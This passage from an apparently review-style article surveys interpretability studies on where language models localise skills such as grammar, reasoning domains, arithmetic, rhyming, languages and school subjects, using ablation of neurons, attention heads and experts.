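Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined grammar more closely. For each of 67 grammatical rules, they found the 1% of units that best distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones, in seven models with up to 7.2 billion parameters. The units were fairly stable, with an overlap of 63% to 95% when the researchers localised them separately on two halves of a rule's sentences. Zeroing a rule's units lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, although the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

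Different agreement rules used many of the same units. Rules about determiners and nouns ("this hat", "these hats") shared 69% of their units with one another, and rules about subjects and verbs shared 40%. Rules about quantifiers, such as "more than" and "at least", shared only 2% with one another and 3% with rules of other kinds. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 rules in any model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Models use a shared mechanism in the early to middle layers for sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place, as in "What did she buy?", but have no unified mechanism for words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context.

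Models may also separate natural grammars from artificial ones. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (January 2025), Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller compared hierarchical rules, which all natural languages use, with rules based on a word's position in the sentence. They found that different components handled the two kinds of rule and confirmed this with ablation. This is evidence against a single grammar region, though all these components could still be separate from those for reasoning.

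### Forty-six tasks in larger models

In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported much clearer divisions. They used eight language tasks, twenty formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. The model might have to decide whether an iron chain dropped into a pool floats or sinks (physical), or how Ali feels after winning a competition (social). Each problem had a slightly altered version with a different answer, and the researchers kept a task only if the model answered both versions correctly at least 60% of the time.

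The study covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, it used attribution patching to rank the hidden neurons of the feed-forward blocks and kept the top 0.1% (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The overlap between these sets, measured the same way as in Hanna and colleagues' work, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

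They then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. The results differed a good deal between domains (overlaps are in per cent and losses in percentage points):

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
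|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most separate of the four domains. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because the difference between its two losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The average same-domain loss of 25.9 points is also heavily weighted toward formal reasoning, whose twenty tasks supply about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

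Separation is also a matter of degree. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%. Most of the top neurons for one task are therefore not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain, but tasks in different domains still share far more than the 0.1% that two random sets would.

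Han and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the four domains from the overlaps without using labels. They used a clustering method to sort the tasks into four groups, which matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This strongly supports the boundaries between domains, but not the number of domains, because the researchers set the number of groups to four.

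The pattern was similar in all six models. Within-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times cross-domain overlap, and the loss from ablation was 6.1 to 12.3 times as large within domains. The models also ranked the pairs of tasks by overlap in a similar order. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.70, which means that their rankings put any two task pairs in the same order about 85% of the time. For the ablation results, the correlation was 0.59. The six models come from four families, so they are not fully independent cases, but this much agreement would be hard to explain by chance.

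### Could the vocabulary explain it?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that merely responded to these topics could produce the same four groups. To check, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by similarity of wording instead of by neurons. The best of four measures, based on a sentence-embedding model, scored 0.39. Qwen2.5-32B's own input token embeddings scored 0.04, no better than chance.

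The researchers also tested whether tasks in the same domain overlapped more than their similarity in wording would predict. These tasks did, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures, but by only 0.14 with the sentence model. Meaning therefore seems to explain part of the pattern, but not all of it.

The comparison with GPT-2 addresses the same worry. In GPT-2, language separated from reasoning, but the kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3%, 5% and 9% of the time on formal, physical and social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored lower than that on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks.

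GPT-2 is an imperfect control. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that change the answer between two versions of a prompt, but GPT-2's answer seldom changed, so its rankings for reasoning may be mostly noise. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. A better control would be an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, taken before it could do the tasks.

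The question format could also explain some of the overlap in neurons between the physical tasks. Seven of the nine use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, so they would share any neurons that handle it. The evidence for arithmetic is more convincing because sums written in symbols and sums written in words drew on many of the same neurons.

### Why the studies disagree

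The within-domain overlaps in the two main studies are closer than one would expect from their conclusions. Formal tasks had a median overlap of 0.15 with one another in Hanna and colleagues' circuits, and language tasks had an average overlap of 0.099 in Han and colleagues' neuron sets. The studies differ mainly in the overlap between domains, which was 0.11 in Hanna and colleagues' study and 0.03 in Han and colleagues'.

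One reason is that Hanna and colleagues treat a whole feed-forward block as a single part. In the models that Han and colleagues used, one block contains roughly 28,000 to 33,000 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block without sharing any neurons. But size is not the whole explanation. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with individual numbers from the components' outputs, overlap was low between nearly all tasks, formal or not.

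The measured overlap also depends on how many parts the researchers keep. Han and colleagues kept the few neurons with the strongest effects, while Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until the circuit could recover 85% of the model's performance. A set large enough to perform the task will include general components that many tasks need. When Han and colleagues widened their sets from 0.1% to 5% of the neurons, overlap became 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, almost the same as Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. The match is partly luck, since one study compared neurons and the other edges, but it suggests that the strongest neurons are specialised and work with many weaker ones that are not, in which case both studies could be right.

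Han and colleagues also measured neurons only at the last position before the answer, and left out attention heads. Much of the processing of a problem happens at earlier positions, where tasks from different domains might share more components. Hanna and colleagues' circuits run from the input to the output, so they include this earlier processing.

The choice of language tasks probably also made a difference. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, the part of grammar where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the most sharing. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five tasks do. With more tasks about quantifiers or word order, language might have looked less unified in the larger models too.

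"Language" also means something different in each study. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, so their units may include everything a model needs to make sense of text. Han and colleagues compared two readable versions of a problem that differ in a detail such as "this" or "these", so the model can still read after the neurons behind that detail are removed. In one demonstration, they removed the top 5% of language neurons from Qwen2.5-32B and asked it how heat changes a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammar and spelling mistakes. When they removed the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about the physics. This is a single example, but it is close to the double dissociation that the earlier localiser could not show.

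Finally, the models in Hanna and colleagues' study were at most a third the size of the smallest in Han and colleagues', and had not been trained to follow instructions. Separate neurons for reasoning might appear only once a model reasons well, as the GPT-2 result hints. But size made no consistent difference among the larger models. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap rose from 3.5 in the smaller Mistral model to 4.3 in the larger, and fell from 4.8 to 4.1 between the two Qwen models. Running both methods on the same model with the same tasks would show which of these differences matters most.

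### Why separate neurons might form

One explanation for specialised areas in the brain is that they save energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less if only a few neurons are active for each task. Han and colleagues point out that this cannot explain their result, because nothing in a language model's training penalises it for having many active neurons. If specialised areas develop in models anyway, specialisation does not require a pressure to save energy.

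They propose that the cause is instead interference between tasks, both while the model runs and while it learns. For example, to predict the last words of a detective novel, a model may have to simultaneously parse the sentence, rule out suspects, judge their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window.

The experiments fit this account but do not test it, because Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference. Separate neurons could also form because the tasks need different information. For example, a neuron that detects plural nouns is not useful for long division, whether or not it would interfere. Separate neurons also do not fully prevent signals from mixing, because they all add their outputs to the same residual stream. To keep the signals separate there, the outputs must also point in different directions.

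Researchers could directly test whether interference during processing drives the separation by training small models on two skills. Some models would need both skills in the same texts, and others would need them in separate texts. If processing interference is the cause, the first group should develop more distinct neurons. To test for interference during learning, researchers could train a finished model further on one domain and measure what it forgets. Language shares only 1.0% of its top neurons with other domains by Han and colleagues' measure, while physical reasoning shares 4.7%, so further training on arithmetic should harm grammar less than it harms physical reasoning.

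### Building the separation in

If interference holds models back, dividing the work on purpose should help. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built models that do this from small existing ones, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer to serve as experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the four.

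The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. They then trained only the router on the same examples, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without these labels. The experts largely kept their roles through the final stage, although nothing in that stage required it. If having the experts share the work had been much better for performance, training might have undone the division.

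Ablation confirmed the experts' roles. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark, much as zeroing the language units did in ordinary models.

These models also provide a rare check on localisers, because the researchers know where each function should be. The localiser based on hard and easy sums correctly favoured the logic expert. The one based on sentences and non-words favoured the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones, which supports the suspicion that it picks up more than language. The social localiser was poor at finding the social expert, though better in the larger model, so its failures in ordinary models are weak evidence that those models have no units for social reasoning.

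The results provide less evidence about interference. The researchers compared their models with an ordinary model and with one that had four experts but no assigned roles, all trained on the same data. The version with assigned roles matched or outperformed both on reasoning benchmarks, so dividing the work by brain-like domains does little harm to performance. Showing that mixing the domains had impaired the other models would require a clear and consistent advantage.

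Experts without assigned roles may specialise much less than they appear to. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Cohere's Command A+, which has 128 experts and 218 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the experts into families by the inputs the router sent them, and registered the groups before ablating them. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared in the ablation tests.

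## Which skills depend on a few components, and which do not?

Researchers can look for the attention heads that a skill depends on by switching off each head in turn and testing the model's accuracy on that skill. They leave off the head whose removal lowers accuracy most, then repeat the process until they have selected five heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds of 1,024 heads require 5,120 evaluations, each on about a hundred questions. Bair and colleagues designed a faster search and used it to look for heads behind mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming.

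### Searching by switching off groups of heads

The method borrows from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. The researcher switches off random groups of heads, records the accuracy each time, and works out which heads best explain the drops.

Take an invented model with six heads and an accuracy of 80%. Four runs, each with three heads off, give these scores:

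| Run | Heads off | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 80 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 40 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 70 |

If the effects of single heads add up, each run gives one equation, so there are four equations for six unknowns and many solutions. One solution is that head 2 is worth 30 points and head 6 is worth 10. Another is that head 2 is worth 40 and head 5 is worth 10, while removing head 1 *raises* accuracy by 10. Both fit all four scores exactly. The method prefers the solution with heads 2 and 6, because its effects total 40 points and those of the alternative total 60. In general, it looks for the effects x that minimise

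(sum of (y − β₀ − Φx)²) / 2M + λ × (sum of |x|)

where y contains the accuracies from M runs, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads off, and Φ records which heads were off in which run. The part before the plus sign measures how badly the effects fit the scores. The part after it penalises large totals, which pushes most effects to zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso.

The search assumes that only a few heads matter for a skill and that their effects roughly add. If both assumptions hold, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads. Doubling the size of the model therefore adds few runs. Bair and colleagues used 100 to 400 runs per search and turned off 1 to 5% of the heads in each run. They got the best results when every head was turned off about equally often.

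The comparison with 5,120 evaluations overstates the saving somewhat. For each model and skill, the researchers tried several group sizes and numbers of runs, then kept the setting whose heads did the most damage. They recommend starting with three values of each, and trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The slow search also found more damaging sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The five heads it found lowered the mathematics score by 55.4 points and the rhyming score by 59.3, compared with 48.4 and 34.5 for the fast search.

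The effects of switching off heads don't simply add up when two heads can do the same job, and the search can detect such a pair only if both are off in the same run. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs switched off 2% of the heads, so a given pair had about a 4% chance of being off together in at least one run.

Heads do interact. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed random sets of heads from a version of the same model while it answered questions on American history. The researchers then fitted the scores with decision trees, which can represent combinations of heads as well as single ones. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the scores in deep layers than in early ones. Including interactions also let the researchers remove more heads than the lasso allowed before accuracy fell.

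For finding mathematics heads, though, modelling interactions between heads brought little benefit. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX on three middle layers for 500 evaluations, and disabling the five heads it selected lowered the score by 41.9 points. Their own search, which ignores interactions, covered all 32 layers in 300 evaluations, and disabling the heads it selected lowered the score by 41.1 points. Ignoring interactions seems harmless when a few heads have large separate effects, but this comparison doesn't show whether that holds for skills for which the model has backup heads.

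### Four skills in six models

Bair and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models. They measured mathematics with GSM8K and programming with MBPP. For swearing, they counted the swear words in answers to 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of a website. For rhyming, they wrote 113 prompts. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, after ablating the top five heads, with the standard deviation over three repetitions of the search. Swearing scores are scaled so that the intact model scores 100.

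| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
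| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |

The same ablations lowered the average score on four general tests by only 0.1 to 3.7 points (1.0 for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B). The tests were HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending to a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice questions on school science) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

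Two controls support the mathematics result. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points on average. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros still caused a 36.3-point loss, so most of the loss from zeroing them does not come from using unnatural zero values.

The evidence for swearing is the least reliable. With only 12 prompts, the standard deviation in Qwen-2.5-14B is nearly as large as the loss. Counting swear words also cannot distinguish a model that has lost the ability to swear from one that now declines to. Still, a single head in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for a loss of 82 points, and every version of the search found it. The losses in programming were much smaller in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head accounted for a loss of 1.4 points and five for about 12, so either the skill is spread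 more widely or the search missed important heads.

The results of Bair and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that larger models localise their skills more strongly. Relative to each Llama model's original score, ablating the mathematics heads reduced performance by 69% in the smallest model, 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest. Among the Qwen models, the smallest lost the most on programming. The largest Qwen model's results are also hard to interpret because it solved only 45.8% of the GSM8K problems before any ablation, compared with 63.5% for the smallest. Perhaps it often failed to give its answer in the expected format, in which case the search may partly have found heads that affect format.

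### What the mathematics heads do

If the heads are used for mathematics in general, heads found with one mathematics test should also matter for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a set of bare sums by 60.2 points, and disabling those found with the sums lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Two of the five heads were on both lists.

The general tests all ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution. A head that the model needs for writing several coherent sentences could therefore be mistaken for a mathematics head. The transfer also answers this objection, because such a head should matter much less for bare sums.

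The objection still applies to Llama-3.2-1B. Disabling its GSM8K heads cut its score on word problems by more than two-thirds but lowered its score on sums by only 2.0 points, and the two lists had no heads in common. The GSM8K heads may help the model read the problem or set out the steps, while other heads do the calculation. The programming heads also transferred best in the largest Llama model, where disabling them lowered the score on a second set of problems, HumanEval, by 15.9 points, compared with 4.0 and 2.0 points in the two smaller models.

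*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) had already described the two heads that appear on both lists in Llama-3.1-8B. In a sum such as 17 + 25, one attends to the 17 and the other to the 25. Removing just these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, which is most of the loss from removing all five. The automatic search found both heads without any information about arithmetic, which is good evidence that it finds real parts of the mechanism.

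If these heads carry the numbers to the place where the model produces its answer, they are necessary but not sufficient, because something else still has to do the adding. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied this later stage in the related model Llama-3-8B in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* Among the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards, they found a compact set that mattered whether a sum appeared in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. With only a few hundred of these neurons active per layer, and the attention heads and earlier layers intact, the model kept nearly all its performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the set did far more damage than removing random neurons.

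### Heads whose removal helps

The search keeps only the heads whose removal does the most harm. But removing a head can also raise accuracy in real models, as it did in the alternative solution for the six-head model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested every head in three small models, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all combinations of up to three. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and measured its effect on another. Removing the chosen heads raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on sums. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3% on sums and from 47.8% to 53.0% on MBPP. Most of the other gains were between one and three percentage points.

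Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model to explain how successful training could leave such heads in place. The model learns two tasks that conflict over one signal, U, which is either 1 or −1. Task A should ignore U, while task B's answer should include 2U. The model cannot treat U differently in the two tasks, so its best compromise is to include U in both, with a squared error of 1 on each. The researchers proved that training from a small random start concentrates the conflicting signal in particular heads. Removing that signal lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

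A large language model has many more ways to tell tasks apart, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this happened in SmolLM3. But the analysis shows that a head can have a clear effect on a task without helping it. A map that lists only the heads a skill needs would leave such a head out.

### Heads for everything and heads for a format

Removing some heads lowers scores on nearly every test. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and the two larger Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average score by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general tests. Without that head, the model kept repeating one sentence of its reasoning on word problems and answered every programming problem with a function that checks for prime numbers.

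This head made almost no difference to swearing or rhyming, so calling it "universal" is slightly exaggerated. A neighbouring head was just as important for mathematics but changed the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Another head, in the first layer, attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, where many models place excess attention.

Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from each skill's list before measuring how specific the remaining heads were. This is reasonable when the aim is to find specialised heads, but it means that the small losses on general tests apply only to the filtered lists. Mathematics depends on the universal heads at least as much as on its own specialised heads.

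A subtler problem arose with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a head that the search found in the first layer lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about chance level. Removing it also caused similar drops in chemistry and computer security and lowered the MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, while scores on mathematics, programming and most other tests hardly changed. The biology test alone could have made the head seem specific to dangerous biology.

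The shared factor is apparently the question format. ARC-Challenge also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but its score rose by 0.4 points. In their usual versions, MMLU and WMDP require the letter of an answer, while ARC-Challenge scoring compares the answers' full text. The head may well therefore help the model connect answers with letters. The smallest Llama model also had a head of this kind.

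In Llama-3.1-8B, the search for attention heads responsible for hazardous knowledge largely failed. Removing the five heads selected for biology lowered the score by 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 for chemistry and 2.6 for computer security. Slower searches also failed to find heads whose removal caused large losses. Unlike calculation, knowledge of a subject does not seem to depend on a handful of heads in this model.

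### Neurons for languages, but not for school subjects

Attention heads mainly move information, so knowledge of a subject might depend on feed-forward neurons. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons devoted to four groups of school subjects: quantitative reasoning, biology and medicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They then used the same method for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons.

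For each neuron, they computed a domain share:

share for a domain = average activity on that domain / sum of the averages over all four domains

If a neuron's average activity is 7 on Chinese and 1 each on English, Spanish and code, its share for Chinese is 7/10, or 0.70. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each domain. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share was above 0.60, and left out the most active 0.1% of neurons to avoid outliers.

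No neuron scored above 0.60 for a group of school subjects, and 99% scored below 0.39. For languages and code, 0.65% of neurons scored above 0.60 in the Llama model, 0.84% in the Mistral model and 1.14% in the Qwen model.

The models can still distinguish the subjects without selective neurons. A linear probe, which can combine many slight preferences, identified a question's subject group with more than 85% accuracy. In a smaller Qwen model, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that patterns of connectivity between neurons also predicted the subject.

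Armstrong and colleagues then tested what happens without the neurons. For each domain, they removed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares and measured the damage to all four domains:

damage = prediction error without these neurons − error without equally many random neurons

They measured error in nats. An increase of one nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token is, typically, divided by about 2.7. Suppose the error on Chinese text is 2.3 nats after a random removal and 6.3 after removing the Chinese neurons. The damage is then 4.0. Repeating this for every combination gives a damage matrix, shown here for two languages with invented numbers:

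| Neurons removed | Damage to English | Damage to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the damage that each set does to its own language. If the neurons are specific to one language, the diagonal values are large and all the others are close to zero.

The real matrices for languages and code were similar to this one. The diagonal entries averaged 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, and the off-diagonal averages were all within 0.06 nats of zero. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the error on English by 0.013 nats and the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct Chinese token fell by a factor of about 5,000.

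These neurons may matter more for writing a language than for understanding it. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, close to where the model produces its next token, and the test measured damage by how well the model predicted that token. A model that could no longer produce Chinese characters would fail this test even if it still understood Chinese. Having the model answer Chinese questions in English would test its understanding separately from its writing.

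### How firm is the result for subjects?

Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for school subjects as flat, but the damage they report seems somewhat specific to the subject. Removing a subject group's neurons lowered accuracy on that group by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, depending on the model, and on the other groups by 0.031 to 0.076. If these are fractions of 1, as seems likely, the losses are 12 to 18 percentage points for the matching group and 3 to 8 for the others. The researchers also state that the matching loss was at most 2.4 times the other loss in every model. That cannot be right, because the model that lost 0.031 on the other groups lost at least 0.121 on the matching group, which is 3.9 times as much. Subjects are clearly much less separable than languages, but the ablations do not show that they are inseparable.

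The domain share could also miss real specialists. Elementary science includes some biology, so a neuron that responded to all biology and nothing else might split its activity equally between two of the four groups. Its largest share would then be 0.50, which is below the threshold.

Averaging over whole questions hides neurons that respond to rare words. For example, a neuron might have an activity of 0.5 on most tokens and 10 on "mitochondria", which occurs once in every 50 tokens of the biology questions. Its average would be 0.69 on biology and 0.5 on each of the other groups, so biology's share would be only about 0.32.

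Finally, the researchers recorded activity only while the models read the questions, without the answer options. Neurons that a model uses to work out an answer may not yet have been active. This matters most for the quantitative group, where much of the skill is working out the answer.

### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their models on 150 GSM8K problems after removing the neurons for each language. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing random neurons:

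| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

The code neurons mattered most in every model, even though the problems are in English. With 150 problems, differences of a few points could easily be chance, and removing neurons at random raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 5.3 points. Losses of 16 to 24 points are less likely to be chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the English and Chinese neurons also mattered, so the effect there is less specific to the code neurons.

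Code neurons may matter for mathematics because some of them do arithmetic. The English text came from Wikipedia, and the Spanish and Chinese text came from collections of translations. These sources presumably contain few calculations, whereas programming problems contain many. A neuron that helped with arithmetic in any format would therefore be most active on code, and would be labelled a "code neuron" only because of the texts chosen for comparison. The shared neurons found by Naganna and colleagues are good candidates for such arithmetic neurons. Han and colleagues also found that mathematics and code tasks shared more important neurons with each other than either did with physical reasoning.

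Naganna and colleagues also took problems that Llama-3-8B solved when written as code but got wrong when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The result is weaker evidence for shared calculation than it looks, because activity copied from later layers may have included the finished answer, which a probe could read from layer 19 onwards.

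### Does the training text decide?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a skill gets dedicated neurons if, and only if, its training text shares few tokens with other training text. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so a training step on Chinese text mostly changes neurons that the model does not need for English. But a question about cells and one about equations share most of their words and grammar, so training on either changes many of the same neurons, and nothing in the training leads the two subjects to use separate ones.

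Programming languages offer a test, because some pairs look more alike than others. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.7% of neurons specialise in one programming language. Removing the C++ neurons lowered Java performance by 35.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 23.6% in a larger Qwen model. This fits the proposal, since C++ and Java have similar syntax. But removing the Python neurons lowered JavaScript performance by 77.6% in the Llama model and hardly at all in the Qwen model. Similarity between the languages cannot explain this difference by itself.

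Armstrong and colleagues also use the proposal to explain why the Chinese neurons mattered for mathematics only in the Llama model. They presume its training text contained the most Chinese mathematics. They give no figures for this, and it would be surprising, since the Qwen models come from a Chinese company.

Mixture-of-experts models provide stronger evidence. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained two such models on the same trillion tokens. In the standard model, each token could go to any expert, and groups of experts came to specialise in word types such as prepositions and definite articles. In the second, all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts, and groups formed around topics such as health, politics and film reviews, although nobody had labelled the documents. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered the standard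 model's score by about 10 points and the second model's by about 1.

In the standard model, specialisation followed tokens rather than subjects, as the proposal predicts. But both models were trained on the same text, so the text alone did not determine how they specialised. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a stronger intervention, in which researchers masked updates during training on Wikipedia to confine knowledge of biology to chosen parameters, then removed that knowledge. Subjects are therefore separable in principle, but ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to separate them.

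The words "only where" are harder to defend. Word problems and the general tests are all in English, yet Bair and colleagues found heads that mattered a great deal for the word problems and little for the general tests. This could be because mathematics has its own tokens (digits and symbols), as swearing certainly does. But almost any word can rhyme, and a single head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B still accounted for 18.6 of the model's 65.5 points on the rhyming test. The reasoning domains that Han and colleagues separated are another difficulty, because similar wording explained only part of the overlap within each domain.

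The studies are consistent if models specialise by operation as well as by vocabulary. Adding two numbers requires a model to retrieve both, and rhyming requires it to use the sound of a word. Few other tasks require these steps, so a head can specialise in them whatever language the text is in. Questions about history and biology mostly require the same operation, recalling a relevant fact, and differ only in the fact recalled. This would explain why disabling five heads can remove much of a model's ability to do arithmetic, but disabling any five could not remove its knowledge of hazardous biology.

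The difference could also come from the methods. Bair and colleagues selected heads by the damage their removal did, whereas Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by their activity, and neither group applied its method to the other's components. Ablating groups of feed-forward neurons and testing the model on school subjects would show whether the null result depends on the method. To test whether separation between tokens explains the difference, researchers could train two small models on the same documents but give one of them a separate set of tokens for every word in the biology texts. If the explanation is right, only that model should develop biology neurons.

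## Do capabilities form a hierarchy?

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three relations between a language model's capabilities, and each needs different evidence.

"Hierarchy" can refer to depth, with early layers doing simple processing, such as joining fragments into words, and later layers building something more abstract from the results. Some order of this kind is inevitable, because each layer works on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The claim becomes interesting if the same kinds of processing happen at the same depths in many models, or if harder problems use more layers.

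A hierarchy can also mean nesting, where a broad skill such as writing contains narrower ones such as writing poems. The neuron modules that Yu and colleagues found split this way as the number of modules rose, but most clusters do too. Ablation would be a better test. Removing the parts that all kinds of writing share should impair every kind, while removing the parts specific to poems should impair only poem writing.

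Finally, one capability can be a prerequisite for another, as subtraction is for long division. To show this, researchers have to train models with and without the simpler skill and compare how well they learn the harder one. Learning the simpler skill should also improve the harder one much more than the reverse. If learning long division improved subtraction just as much, the two skills would be related, but neither would be more basic.

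### NeuroCogMap's four levels

The four levels into which Sun and colleagues sort their capabilities are:

| Level | What it covers | Some of its capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finding explicit names, facts, places and quantities in a text | Attention; context understanding |
| Representation | Building structured meanings and drawing on stored knowledge | Classification; comprehension; code generation |
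| Abstraction | Reasoning about relations, planning, checking one's own work | Causal reasoning; few-shot learning |
| Application | Open-ended situations that involve creativity, norms or other people | Creative generation; ethical reasoning; fairness |

The levels draw on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from the 1950s that teachers use to order learning goals from remembering facts to more demanding ones such as evaluation. Sun and colleagues placed each capability according to what its definition means and how complex it seemed, then checked the placements against the definitions of the levels. The order comes from human ideas about which tasks are complex, not from measurements of a model. Some placements are debatable. For example, code generation is below few-shot learning, although writing a program often takes planning, which belongs to abstraction in this scheme.

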